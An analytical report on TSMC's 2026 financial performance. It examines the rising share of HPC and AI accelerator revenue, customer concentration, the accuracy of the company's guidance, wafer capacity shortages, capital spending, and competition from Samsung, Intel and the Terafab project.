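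HPC's share rose six points from the fourth quarter, partly because smartphone revenue fell seasonally. HPC revenue itself grew 20% in New Taiwan dollars. If phone revenue had stayed at its fourth-quarter level, HPC's share would have been about 59%, so the fall in phone revenue accounts for roughly a third of the increase.

In the fourth quarter of 2025, by contrast, HPC's share of revenue fell even though HPC revenue grew by 4%, because smartphone revenue grew by 11% and total revenue by 5.7%.

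Seasonal changes explain much less of what followed. In the third quarter of 2026, smartphone revenue recovered by 10%, but HPC's share still rose two points because its revenue grew by 22%. The gap between their yearly growth rates had also widened. HPC revenue for the second and third quarters combined was about 57% higher than a year earlier, using an estimate for 2025 made by subtracting the first and fourth quarters from TSMC's full-year figures. Smartphone revenue was roughly 7% higher, although rounding makes that number very uncertain. Growth was still largely company-wide when TSMC reported the 61% in April, but it came mostly from HPC by the time the company reported 68% in October.

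### The growth forecast for AI accelerators

In January, TSMC forecast that revenue from AI accelerators would grow at a compound annual rate in the "mid-to-high-fifties" percent from 2024 to 2029. This is the constant yearly rate that would take revenue from its 2024 level to its 2029 level, so actual growth can vary widely from year to year without making the forecast wrong.

TSMC expected accelerator revenue to grow by 55% to 59% a year from 2024 to 2029, which compounds to between 8.9 and 10.2 times the 2024 amount. Accelerator revenue was about US$22 billion in 2025, so four more years of growth at those rates would bring it to between US$125 billion and US$140 billion, more than the whole company's revenue in 2025 (US$122 billion).

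TSMC expected total revenue to grow by close to 25% a year over the same period, which would roughly triple it. If accelerator revenue and total revenue both grew at their forecast rates from 2025 onwards, accelerators would make up about 45% of revenue in 2029. Total revenue has grown much faster than 25% a year so far, so accelerator revenue would also have to grow faster than forecast to reach that share.

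TSMC has raised its accelerator forecast since January without giving an exact new figure. In April, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked whether the rapid growth in the use of AI models had changed the forecast, and Wei said accelerator growth was "toward higher 50s". In July, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked for an update. Wei declined to give a number because it kept increasing, and said only that growth was "stronger than what we said before".

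The HPC figures offer a partial check on this. HPC revenue was about US$80 billion in the first nine months of 2026, around 54% more than a year earlier. Accelerators were about 31% of HPC in 2025. To produce that 54% growth, all the other HPC chips together would have had to grow by about 52% if accelerators grew by 57%, as forecast, but by only about 33% if accelerators doubled.

The second combination seems more likely. TSMC expected PC sales to fall in 2026 and the number of servers sold to grow by a low-teens percentage, which makes 52% growth in the other chips hard to explain, even with higher prices and more silicon in each machine. This supports Wei's statement that accelerators are growing faster than the January forecast. But demand for CPUs and network chips was also rising, and TSMC has not given a new accelerator share, so the split remains a guess. Whether growth can continue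 at this pace until 2029 depends on the companies that pay for the data centres.

### Where the customers are

North America accounted for 76% of revenue in the first quarter, compared with 77% a year earlier and 74% in the previous quarter. China accounted for 7%. TSMC assigns revenue mainly by the country where the customer has its headquarters, so these figures don't show where the chips go. If an American company designs a chip and a data centre in Europe installs it, the sale still counts as North American.

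The North American share is also a poor measure of AI demand. North American customers accounted for 76% of revenue and HPC for 61%, so at least 15 percentage points of the North American share came from other products. Phone chips for Apple presumably make up much of that.

### The largest customers

TSMC must disclose any customer that brings in at least 10% of its revenue, but it doesn't publish the names. Its annual report for 2025 lists two, as TSMC gives them:

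| | 2024 (NT$ billion) | Share | 2025 (NT$ billion) | Share | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 352.3 | 12% | 727.0 | 19% | 106% |
| Customer B | 624.3 | 22% | 645.2 | 17% | 3% |
| All others | 1,917.7 | 66% | 2,436.9 | 64% | 27% |

Customer A is almost certainly Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already said that Nvidia was TSMC's largest customer, according to a Taiwan News report that user nl (2026) posted on the SemiWiki forum. Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom* also ranks Nvidia first, with Apple second. Nvidia's purchases more than doubled in 2025 and accounted for about 41% of the increase in TSMC's revenue that year.

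Nvidia's 19% share of revenue is about the same as the share from all AI accelerators, but TSMC also makes accelerators for other companies, including AMD. Some of what Nvidia buys must therefore fall outside the accelerator category, probably graphics chips for games, CPUs and network chips. Apple's purchases also span more than one category, since its processors for tablets and PCs belong to HPC.

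TSMC's dependence on its one or two largest customers has changed less than Nvidia's rise suggests. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC gives the largest customer's share of revenue as 23% in 2022, 25% in 2023 and 22% in 2024, so the 19% in 2025 was the lowest of the four years. The two largest together accounted for 36% in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. The ten largest customers' share, however, rose from 68% in 2022 to 76% in 2024, and most of that increase came from the customers in third to tenth place.

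TSMC's ten largest customers accounted for 84% of its unpaid customer bills at the end of 2025, down from 93% a year earlier. This drop is weak evidence that sales became less concentrated over the year, because the amount owed on a single day depends on when each customer orders and pays.

In July, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research suggested that the five largest customers were becoming more important to TSMC than ever, and asked about the risk. Wei said it was not a concern, because some customers were growing very fast and there were "a lot of new players in the AI industry". Customers other than the top two increased their purchases by 27% in 2025, which partly supports his view, but those figures end before most of the rise in HPC's share. Having more customers also doesn't necessarily spread the risk, because Nvidia, AMD and the designers of custom AI chips sell largely to the same few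 cloud providers. If those providers cut their spending, many of TSMC's customers would reduce their orders at the same time.

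## What the raised outlook said and how it turned out

In April 2026, TSMC raised its forecast of revenue growth for the year from "close to 30%" to "above 30%", measured in US dollars. By October, it had raised the forecast to about 44%. TSMC's forecasts for single quarters were much more accurate, but revenue reached or passed the top of the forecast range in each of the first three quarters.

### Guidance, targets and analysts' estimates

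Guidance is a company's published forecast of its own results for a stated period. TSMC gives ranges for the coming quarter's revenue, gross margin and operating margin, and a single growth rate for the whole year, usually with a qualifier such as "close to" or "slightly above". The revenue forecasts are in US dollars, and the margin forecasts depend on an assumed exchange rate.

TSMC aims for a 56% gross margin over the long term, but this target is not a forecast for any particular quarter.

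Analysts usually start their forecasts from the company's guidance but don't have to accept it. LSEG's estimate of first-quarter revenue was NT$1,125 billion, or about US$35.6 billion, above the US$35.2 billion midpoint of TSMC's range. The analysts also had the monthly revenue figures, and they evidently expected a result in the upper half of the range.

Companies have good reason to set guidance low. Investors trust a company's forecasts less after it misses one, but few complain when revenue is higher than forecast. On the April call, Su gave the usual reminder that forward-looking statements carry significant risks and referred listeners to the "safe harbor" notice in TSMC's release. Such notices help protect a company from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, but they don't stop investors from losing trust in it.

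TSMC was also more exposed to bad surprises than most companies. An earthquake or a power cut can stop production immediately, and a foundry with full factories has little spare capacity to make up the loss. Unexpectedly strong demand is harder to exploit, since a new fab takes two to three years to build.

But low guidance becomes less informative once outsiders expect a company to beat it, because they adjust it upward themselves. Just before TSMC's October call, Morningstar's *AI Demand Extends TSMC's Record Earnings Streak* (2026), a Dow Jones report, described the company's full-year forecast as conservative and "due for another upgrade", and TSMC raised it the same day.

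### What TSMC forecast in April

TSMC expected second-quarter revenue of US$39.0 billion to US$40.2 billion. At the midpoint, revenue would be 10% higher than in the first quarter and 32% higher than a year earlier. The company forecast a gross margin of 65.5% to 67.5% and an operating margin of 56.5% to 58.5%, assuming an exchange rate of NT$31.7 to the US dollar. According to LSEG's transcript, Huang expected the tax rate to rise to about 20% in the second quarter because of a tax on undistributed earnings, but he kept the full-year forecast at 17% to 18%.

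Wei expressed "strong confidence" that 2026 revenue would grow "above 30%" in US dollars. Sunny Lin, an analyst at UBS, paraphrased this as "a bit higher than 30%" and asked how much more was possible. Wei suggested waiting until July, when TSMC would have "a more precise number to share".

The minimum of 30% growth was easy to reach. TSMC's revenue in 2025 was US$122 billion, so 30% growth meant about US$158.6 billion in 2026. First-quarter revenue was US$35.9 billion, and the midpoint of the second-quarter forecast was US$39.6 billion, for a total of US$75.5 billion. TSMC therefore needed US$83.1 billion in the second half, only about 10% more than in the first.

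TSMC could have met its raised outlook by increasing revenue 3% to 4% in each of the last two quarters, compared with 6% in the first quarter and the 10% it expected in the second. Second-half revenue would then have been about a quarter higher than a year earlier, compared with a 36% increase in the first half. Even if revenue had stayed flat after the second quarter, full-year revenue would have risen by more than 26%.

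Such a slowdown would have been hard to reconcile with the rest of the call. Wei said demand was still increasing, supply would remain very tight into 2027, and the new 2-nanometre process was attracting strong demand from both phone and AI customers. TSMC therefore probably already expected growth well above 30% and had not decided how much of it to promise.

Wei said he was being "prudent" because rising component prices were hurting sales of phones, PCs and other consumer products, and because the war in the Middle East had made the world economy less predictable.

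### How the quarterly forecasts turned out

Revenue in the table is in US$ billions.

| | Forecast | Midpoint | Result | Result against midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | 34.6–35.8 | 35.2 | 35.90 | +2.0% |
| Q2 2026 | 39.0–40.2 | 39.6 | 40.2 | +1.5% |
| Q3 2026 | 44.6–45.8 | 45.2 | 46.72 | +3.4% |
| Q4 2026 | 52.3–54.3 | 53.3 | due in January 2027 | |

The first-quarter result was just above the top of its range at the quarter's average exchange rate. The second-quarter result was at the top of its range. According to 박's figures, the third-quarter result was US$0.92 billion above the top of its range.

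Revenue grew by 12.0% in the second quarter and 16.2% in the third, and most of the increase came from the two newest nodes. If wafers bring in about 85% of revenue, as heise calculated, 3-nanometre chips accounted for about US$2.6 billion of the US$4.3 billion increase in the second quarter and nearly US$3 billion of the US$6.5 billion increase in the third. The 2-nanometre node added roughly US$1 billion in the second quarter and US$2 billion in the third.

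Uncertainty about 2-nanometre chips partly excuses TSMC's caution in April. TSMC had not yet reported separate revenue from them, and sales depended on how quickly it could raise output and when customers launched their products. The 3-nanometre chips are less of an excuse, because TSMC had been making them in volume since 2022. In July, TSMC said it had "a very good idea" of its customers' product and production plans for several years ahead.

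TSMC's margin forecasts were also low, especially for the operating margin. That margin was 60.3% in the second quarter, 1.8 points above the top of the forecast range, and 58.7% in the third, against a forecast of 56% to 58%. This was partly because TSMC spent 7.8% of revenue on research, sales and administration in each quarter, less than the 9% implied by the midpoints of its forecasts.

TSMC does not forecast its profit in New Taiwan dollars, but the midpoints of its revenue and operating margin forecasts, converted at its assumed exchange rate, imply an operating profit of about NT$722 billion for the second quarter and NT$824 billion for the third. Actual operating profit was about NT$766 billion and NT$877 billion, both around 6% higher. TSMC's revenue forecasts were more accurate than these implied profit forecasts.

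### The full-year forecast

TSMC changed its full-year forecast at each of the next two calls. Each amount below is 2025 revenue increased by the forecast growth rate, minus the first-half revenue TSMC had reported or expected at the time.

| | Forecast growth in 2026 | Implied revenue for the year | Implied revenue in the second half | Second half compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | close to 30% | just under US$159 billion | | |
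| April | above 30% | more than US$159 billion | more than US$83 billion | at least 10% higher |
| July | slightly above 40% | just over US$171 billion | about US$95 billion | about 25% higher |
| October | about 44% | about US$176 billion | about US$100 billion | about 31% higher |

Wei kept his promise in July, when TSMC changed its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from "above 30%" to "slightly above 40%". The new wording was more informative because it gave a rough upper limit as well as a lower one. Most of the increase came from the second half, for which TSMC now expected about US$12 billion more revenue than the minimum implied in April. The second quarter added little, because its revenue was only US$0.6 billion above the midpoint of the forecast.

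The July forecast was still too low. If third-quarter revenue came in at the midpoint, the forecast implied about US$50 billion for the fourth quarter. Analysts seem to have largely accepted this. Before the October call they expected US$50.35 billion, according to 张, which would have meant growth of 41% to 42% for the year. The midpoint of TSMC's new forecast for the quarter was US$53.3 billion, 6% higher than analysts expected, and even the bottom of the range was well above their figure.

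In *台積電法說》全年營收成長上修至44%！AI需求、2奈米擴產與毛利率展望 8要點一次看*, 黃 (2026) counts the October increase in TSMC's sales growth forecast, to 44%, as its third of the year. If the increase is measured from exactly 40%, about a third of it came from the better third quarter and the rest from the fourth-quarter forecast. The company left its capital budget unchanged this time, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

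If TSMC's fourth-quarter forecast is right, second-half revenue will be about 20% higher than the minimum implied in April and about 50% higher than in the second half of 2025. That would mean growth accelerated sharply in a period when the April forecast allowed for a slowdown.

### Whether TSMC usually forecasts low

TSMC also beat its quarterly revenue forecasts in the second half of 2025. Third-quarter revenue of US$33.1 billion was "slightly ahead" of guidance, according to TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). The company then expected revenue to fall by about 1% in the fourth quarter, according to a summary of that call on the website VectorShift. Revenue instead rose by 1.9% to US$33.73 billion (TSMC, 2026), which Huang again called "slightly ahead" of the forecast.

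That makes five quarters in a row with revenue at or above the top of the range, assuming "slightly ahead" meant the same in 2025 as in April 2026. If the quarters were independent and TSMC's forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low, the chance of five results in a row above the midpoint would be 1 in 32, and the chance of five at or above the top would be lower still. But the quarters aren't independent, because the same unexpected growth in AI demand could have raised revenue in all of them. The streak is therefore weaker evidence that TSMC's forecasts tend to be too low than these odds suggest.

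TSMC can also beat a forecast because of exchange rates rather than caution. Its gross margin in the third quarter of 2025 was 2 percentage points above the top of its forecast, and VectorShift lists a more favourable exchange rate as one of the two main causes. TSMC publishes the rate it assumes and does not claim to predict currencies.

The full-year forecasts show a similar pattern. In October 2025, TSMC raised its growth forecast for that year to "close to mid-30%" in US dollars, and actual growth was about 36%. A large error was unlikely with only one quarter left. Its January and April forecasts are harder to get right, and the 2026 ones were off by about 14 percentage points.

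The downturn of 2023 is the main evidence that TSMC does not always forecast low. In January of that year, it expected revenue to grow slightly in US dollars, but revenue fell. TSMC (2023) reported third-quarter revenue of US$17.28 billion, down 14.6% from a year earlier. TSMC (2024) reported US$23.50 billion for the same quarter a year later, up 36.0%.

TSMC's early forecasts were therefore too high when demand weakened and too low when it surged, as one would expect from a company that changes its view gradually as orders come in and is somewhat more cautious in good times. Its low forecasts for 2025 and 2026 are a poor reason to assume that it would also forecast low just before a downturn.

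The swing between 2023 and 2024 also helps to justify TSMC's caution about promising that the boom will continue. The company's quarterly revenue went from shrinking by 15% to growing by 36% within a year.

TSMC's stated reasons for caution have changed less than its results. In October 2025 it cited tariffs and weak demand from price-conscious consumers, according to VectorShift. In April 2026 it cited component prices and the war, and in July and October it cited component prices and the wider economy. The concern about consumers was justified, since smartphone revenue fell 4% in the second quarter and grew only modestly over the year.

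Phones had become too small a part of the business for this to explain the low forecasts. If third-quarter smartphone revenue had been 20% lower, TSMC's total revenue would have been about US$2 billion lower, at about US$44.8 billion, still within the range it had forecast in July. The larger error was in forecasting high-performance computing, which accounted for most of the growth in both quarters.

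### The October outlook and 2027

TSMC forecast revenue of US$52.3 billion to US$54.3 billion for the fourth quarter of 2026, according to 张's text of the October call. Assuming an exchange rate of NT$31.8 to the US dollar, it expected a gross margin of 65% to 67% and an operating margin of 56.5% to 58.5%. Revenue at the midpoint would be 14% higher than in the third quarter and 58% higher than a year earlier.

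The 58% yearly growth expected for the fourth quarter overstates the acceleration from 41% in the third. Part of the increase comes from a weak comparison, because revenue had grown by only 1.9% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. Growth from the previous quarter was expected to slow slightly, from 16% to 14%.

The US$2.0 billion range is also wider than the US$1.2 billion ranges of the previous three quarters, even relative to revenue. TSMC did not say why. The rapid growth of 2-nanometre production may have made the quarter harder to predict, since a lot of revenue can move from one quarter to another if a large increase in output comes a few weeks earlier or later.

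Most of the revenue behind the full-year growth forecast of about 44% has already been reported. TSMC's revenue for the first nine months was US$122.8 billion, about as much as in all of 2025, and any fourth-quarter result within the forecast range would put full-year growth between 43% and 45%. If TSMC beats the midpoint of that range by as much as it did on average in the first three quarters, fourth-quarter revenue will be about US$54.5 billion, slightly above the top of the range.

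TSMC gave no growth forecast for 2027 in its prepared remarks. Wei said the company was planning cautiously for that year because of component prices and economic uncertainty, but he expected the annual capacity of the 2-nanometre family to more than double. According to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, TSMC had seen no sign of slowing demand and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

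Huang was more cautious about margins. He expected overseas factories to take nearly 2 percentage points off the gross margin in 2026, and more over the next several years as additional American fabs start production.

If quarterly revenue throughout 2027 stayed at the US$53.3 billion TSMC is forecast to earn in the fourth quarter of 2026, the year's total would be about US$213 billion, 21% more than in 2026. Growth of around 20% in 2027 would therefore require almost no increase beyond the quarterly level expected at the end of 2026, although revenue may dip at first because the first quarter is typically weaker.

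The same arithmetic makes TSMC's forecast of close to 25% growth a year from 2024 to 2029 look low. That rate would take revenue from about US$90 billion in 2024 to about US$275 billion in 2029. After two years of much faster growth, TSMC would need to grow only about 16% a year from 2027 onwards to reach that total. Wei has already said that TSMC's forecast for AI accelerators over the same period may be conservative, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026).

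## Why TSMC could not make enough wafers

In April 2026, TSMC's customers wanted more chips than it could make, so its revenue depended mainly on how many wafers its factories could produce. Decisions from several years earlier had largely fixed that number. TSMC responded by raising its spending and adding capacity for 3-nanometre chips, but the first of the new factories will not produce in volume until 2027. Analysts have repeatedly asked whether it should have raised spending earlier and by more.

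### Clean rooms, machines and time

A chip factory needs a clean room, where the air is almost free of dust, and many machines to put in it. The newest nodes also require lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. On the April call, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan suggested that a lack of clean-room space was slowing TSMC down. According to LSEG's transcript, Wei answered that the company was working with builders and equipment suppliers to bring its schedule forward.

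A chip factory starts production long after its building is finished. TSMC had completed the building for its second Arizona factory by January 2026, but expects volume production only in the third quarter of 2027, about a year and a half later. In October it was still moving machines in.

Equipment has also become harder to get. In July, TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion. By October, Huang was calling equipment supply tight, according to 张, though he said TSMC had worked with its suppliers well in advance.

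TSMC has given these typical times on its calls:

| Task | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Build a new factory | 2–3 years |
| Raise its production to full volume | 1–2 years |
| Prepare to design a chip for an advanced process (customer) | 2–3 years |
| Develop a new node such as A14, build capacity and reach high volume | 5–7 years |

Some of this work overlaps, since customers can design chips while TSMC builds the factory. But a new factory takes three to five years to reach full production, so TSMC would have had to start one between early 2021 and early 2023 for it to be running at full volume in early 2026. Most of that period came before OpenAI set off the AI boom by releasing ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

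Money spent now therefore does little for current supply. In January, Brett Simpson of Arete Research asked whether the 2026 budget would bring supply and demand into balance in 2027. Wei said it would add "almost none" to output in 2026 and "a little bit" in 2027 (TSMC). He was looking to 2028 and 2029 for a significant increase. Until then, TSMC would concentrate on getting more wafers from its existing factories.

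TSMC has raised output more than the long building times for new factories might suggest. It shipped 28% more wafers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Between the first and third quarters, its revenue from 3-nanometre chips rose by about 70%, assuming wafers kept the same share of total revenue, although none of the new 3-nanometre factories had opened. Revenue from 5-nanometre chips stayed about flat, which would fit with TSMC converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre production. Some of the increase may have come from seasonal phone orders or higher prices, and TSMC doesn't publish its capacity for each node.

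### More capacity for an established node

TSMC does not normally add capacity to a node once the node has reached its target. In April it made an exception for 3-nanometre chips because of demand for AI.

The usual practice made sense when customers moved quickly to newer nodes. In January, Sunny Lin of UBS said that a node's revenue used to peak in its second or third year of mass production, but could now keep rising into its fourth or fifth. Wei attributed this to new groups of customers adopting each node after the first ones. A factory built late in a node's life now has more years to earn back its cost.

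| 3-nanometre factory | Start of volume production, April plan | October plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second factory | 2028 | 2028 |
| Tainan, another factory | Not in the plan | First half of 2028 |

At least two of the first three factories, which Wei presented as new factories to meet demand, were already under way. The Arizona building was complete, and construction in Kumamoto had started by January, when TSMC had not yet decided what the factory would make. Focus Taiwan reported in April that Taiwan's government had approved the company's new production plan. The first Tainan factory was due to start production within 15 months of the announcement, much less than TSMC's usual building time, so work had probably begun there too. The April plan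 was partly a decision about how to use buildings that TSMC would have had anyway.

Two of the three sites are abroad partly because TSMC reserves land in Taiwan for its newest node, whose production engineers need to work closely with its researchers. In April that node was N2, which TSMC was introducing at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. In October TSMC announced the second extra factory in Tainan, which suggests that the shortage had become serious enough for it to give an older node more of its land in Taiwan.

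TSMC also planned to close two old factories, Fab 2 and Fab 5, and use the space to support advanced production. Fab 2 uses 6-inch wafers. Fab 5 uses 8-inch wafers and specialises in gallium nitride, a material for power electronics. Wei said TSMC could still supply all its existing customers without the two factories.

By July, however, some older processes were short of capacity too. AI data centres need many power-management chips, which TSMC makes on nodes such as 90 and 180 nanometres. Wei said TSMC was increasing capacity for the more valuable chips made on older processes. His examples were a factory in Japan for image sensors and one in Germany for automotive and industrial chips, neither of which would obviously ease a shortage of power-management chips.

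### Capital spending

TSMC spent US$101 billion on factories and equipment from 2023 to 2025. In January it budgeted US$52 billion to US$56 billion for 2026 alone, in April it said it would spend close to the top of that range, and in July it raised the range to US$60 billion to US$64 billion. Spending as a share of revenue, known as capital intensity, has changed much less:

| | Capital spending (US$ billion) | Revenue (US$ billion) | Spending as a share of revenue |
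|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29.8 | about 90 | 33% |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 122 | 34% |
| 2026, January forecast | 52–56 | just under 159 | 33–35% |
| 2026, April forecast | close to 56 | more than 159 | up to 35% |
| 2026, July forecast | 60–64 | about 171 | 35–37% |
| 2026, October forecast | 60–64 | about 176 | 34–36% |
| First nine months of 2026 | 40.6 | 122.8 | 33% |

In April, Huang told Lin that revenue had grown faster than capital spending in the past few years and that TSMC aimed to continue this, so he did not expect a surge in capital intensity. Revenue did grow faster in 2024, but in 2025 spending grew by 37% and revenue by 36%. In 2026, spending will grow by 47% to 56% if TSMC uses its budget, while revenue is forecast to grow by about 44%.

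TSMC may not spend its whole budget. To do so, it would have to spend between US$19.4 billion and US$23.4 billion in the fourth quarter, at least 40% more than the US$13.8 billion it spent in the third. This is possible because payments for machines can vary a lot from quarter to quarter, but its spending over the first nine months is also consistent with the budget it had in April.

A bigger budget also doesn't buy proportionately more capacity. In July, Felix Pan of KGI Securities asked why the budget had risen so much since January. Wei cited growing demand as the main reason and rising machine prices as another.

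Investors expect another large increase in capital spending in 2027. According to 张, Goldman Sachs forecasts US$85 billion and UBS US$90 billion, while the average in a Bloomberg survey is US$75 billion. If spending were 35% of revenue, the Bloomberg figure would imply revenue of about US$214 billion, roughly what TSMC would earn if revenue stayed at its forecast fourth-quarter level all year. The UBS figure would imply US$257 billion, or growth of 46%. If TSMC spends as much as UBS forecasts but revenue grows more slowly than that, capital intensity will rise above 35%.

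### The Arizona commitment

In July, TSMC added US$100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to US$265 billion. Wei said the extra money would pay for "probably" four or more factories, including wafer and packaging plants. TSMC's first Arizona factory has been producing in high volume since late 2024. In January, the company was building a third and applying for permits for a fourth.

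The US$265 billion has no timetable, so it can't be compared directly with the annual budget, but it equals more than four years of TSMC's entire capital spending at the 2026 rate. When Lin and Mehdi Hosseini of Susquehanna asked for dates in July, Wei said the schedule would depend on the market and customer demand. TSMC can therefore slow the project if orders weaken.

American customers want the option of having their chips made in the United States, and TSMC says it builds abroad only where customers need it and governments give enough support. It has said Arizona will eventually have around 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips. Most of the expansion is in Taiwan, where the company plans 13 advanced wafer and packaging factories over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad.

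### Whether TSMC invested too little

The case that TSMC's caution has held back the AI industry, as analysts' questions on the calls suggest it, depends on four claims:

1. Customers want many more advanced wafers than TSMC can make.
2. The shortage of wafers, and not of something else, limits how much AI hardware the industry can build.
3. TSMC could have built more capacity in time.
4. TSMC has less reason to avoid a shortage than its customers do.

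In July, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts assumed that demand for chips at 3 nanometres and below was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the gap was even larger. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave no number but called it "a very big gap". These chips brought in about US$11 billion in the second quarter, so the analysts' assumption would mean roughly US$3 billion to US$6 billion in lost sales per quarter at TSMC's current prices.

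In January, Wei also supported the claim that wafers were the main constraint. A cloud provider had told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and that he should not worry about anything else. He had also checked the supply of power, turbines, server racks and cooling systems and found no serious obstacle. Since then, other shortages have made the claim less certain. Memory is scarce, and in July Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. Without enough memory and packaging, a customer can't turn extra wafers into more finished AI processors.

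The claim that TSMC could have built more capacity is the hardest to judge. The company spent US$167 billion in the five years to 2025, including US$101 billion in the last three, so it averaged about US$33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022. It spent only about US$30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024, when extra investment could have increased supply in 2026 and 2027.

Investing cautiously was reasonable in 2023, because revenue was falling, but it is harder to defend in 2024. Revenue was growing quickly again, and according to Simpson, TSMC had been short of capacity for AI customers since 2024. It also had the money to invest more. Calculated from the growth rates TSMC reported for 2025, its free cash flow in 2024 was about NT$870 billion and its dividends were about NT$363 billion. The remaining NT$500 billion or so (about US$15 billion) would have paid for a 50% increase in investment.

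Even so, this is easier to see in 2026 than it was in 2024. To build enough capacity, TSMC would have had to expect a much larger boom than it forecast, and machine makers would have had to deliver the extra equipment. Consistently investing about a third of revenue works well when growth is steady, but it leaves a company short when demand suddenly accelerates, because the company bases its spending on current sales and gets the new capacity years later.

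The argument about incentives explains why TSMC might accept this. When TSMC turns away an order, it loses the price of the wafers, but its customers lose sales of finished processors and the cloud providers lose sales of services that would have used them. If TSMC builds too much capacity, it bears most of the cost. Hariharan made a similar point in TSMC's favour in January, when he told Wei that TSMC was "putting up all the capital in this industry".

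Wei replied that careless investment would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure". The cost of idle capacity depends on how much the company overbuilds. If TSMC spread the expense evenly over five years, US$10 billion of unused capacity would cost US$2 billion a year, about 3% of its 2025 operating profit. If all the capacity bought with a US$56 billion budget sat idle, the annual cost would be about 18% of that profit, and a downturn that severe would leave older factories idle too. The risk of disaster is a good argument against building everything customers request, but a weak one against having invested somewhat more in 2024.

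In April, Lin asked whether TSMC might spend more to stop customers going elsewhere, and Wei said its capacity plans followed customer demand, not competitors. In July, Wei told Hariharan that TSMC considered the competition "every time". These answers are hard to reconcile, although customers' needs could still matter more than rivals' plans.

Wei's better argument is that customers' forecasts can't be added up. He said he believed each customer was telling him the truth, but added, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." For example, two chip designers may each expect to win the same data-centre order, and a foundry that built enough capacity for both would have too much. TSMC therefore compares customers' forecasts with its own estimate of the whole market. It also talks to the cloud providers, some of which now ask it directly for capacity. By October it was sending teams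 to check the construction and power supply of American data centres.

It is sensible for TSMC to discount its customers' forecasts somewhat, but it seems to have discounted them too much recently, since it has had to raise both its revenue forecast and its spending plans during 2026. The critics' case is therefore stronger for 2024 than for 2026, when TSMC is increasing its spending by about half. Nobody will know whether that increase is enough until the new factories open.

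### Samsung, Intel and Terafab

A long shortage gives customers a reason to look elsewhere. In April, Hariharan said Tesla had signed deals with Samsung and suggested that tight capacity was the main reason customers were leaving. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* describes Tesla as working with both TSMC and Samsung on its next AI chips. Samsung also makes a processor called the LPU for Nvidia. Charles Shi of Needham said investors saw this as perhaps Samsung's first real success in AI chips. He noted, however, that Nvidia had acquired the business behind the LPU, so the choice of Samsung was partly historical. Wei said TSMC was already working on the next LPU.

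Wei called Intel a "formidable" competitor in April, but said there were "no shortcuts" in the foundry business. In July, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley noted that Samsung was making huge profits from memory and Intel had the support of the US government. Wei replied that money and government help were welcome, but technology, manufacturing and customers' trust mattered more. He said choosing a foundry was not like buying milk from 7-Eleven, where a customer who dislikes one brand can go to another shop.

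His argument applies less to Samsung and Intel, which already have advanced factories, than to a newcomer. Switching to them is still slow, but customers don't have to wait for a factory to be built. How well they can replace TSMC also depends on the node. SemiWiki, an industry website, argues that TSMC's 3-nanometre process has no competition among foundries.

TSMC's share of the foundry market has risen slightly during the shortage. That is only limited evidence that customers are staying, because current sales come from chips they designed years ago. If the shortage is driving customers to Samsung or Intel now, most of the effect on market share will appear near the end of the decade.

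The most ambitious alternative is Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in Texas. It would supply chips for cars, humanoid robots and AI data centres in space. Intel joined the project in April. In August, the governor of Texas announced that SpaceX would build the factory in Grimes County, with more than US$16.8 billion of investment in the first phase (Zhang, 2026, *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab*). SpaceX and Tesla have agreed on a general framework but must still negotiate specific projects, schedules and spending.

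If construction started in August 2026 and took as long as Wei says is normal, the factory would be ready in 2028 or 2029 and reach full output between 2029 and 2031. Intel's experience might shorten the climb to full output, but Terafab cannot ease the present shortage.

In October, Wei confirmed that TSMC and the Terafab project were discussing whether TSMC could use some of Terafab's capacity. *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026) describes his confirmation as the first public acknowledgement of the talks. Wei was open to different arrangements but insisted that TSMC must run the factory. A week earlier, Musk had said that his own companies would build and operate Terafab, and that TSMC might sublease part of it.

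Control matters to both sides because manufacturing knowledge is what a foundry sells. 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기* that Musk wants to modify standard machines and build his own machines where production is slow. People in the industry fear that a customer so closely involved could learn enough to become a competitor, although Wei did not give this as his reason.

An agreement could also let TSMC add capacity while risking less of its own money, if Musk's companies paid for construction and TSMC ran production. Nothing is settled, however, and TSMC is also considering building in Texas on its own, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

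### Supply in late 2026

TSMC became less definite during the year about when supply would catch up with demand. In January, Wei hoped the gap would narrow in 2028 and 2029. When Hariharan asked in July whether TSMC would still be short at the end of 2027, Wei declined to give a guarantee but said he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip.

In October he said the gap was still large. He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC was expanding (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

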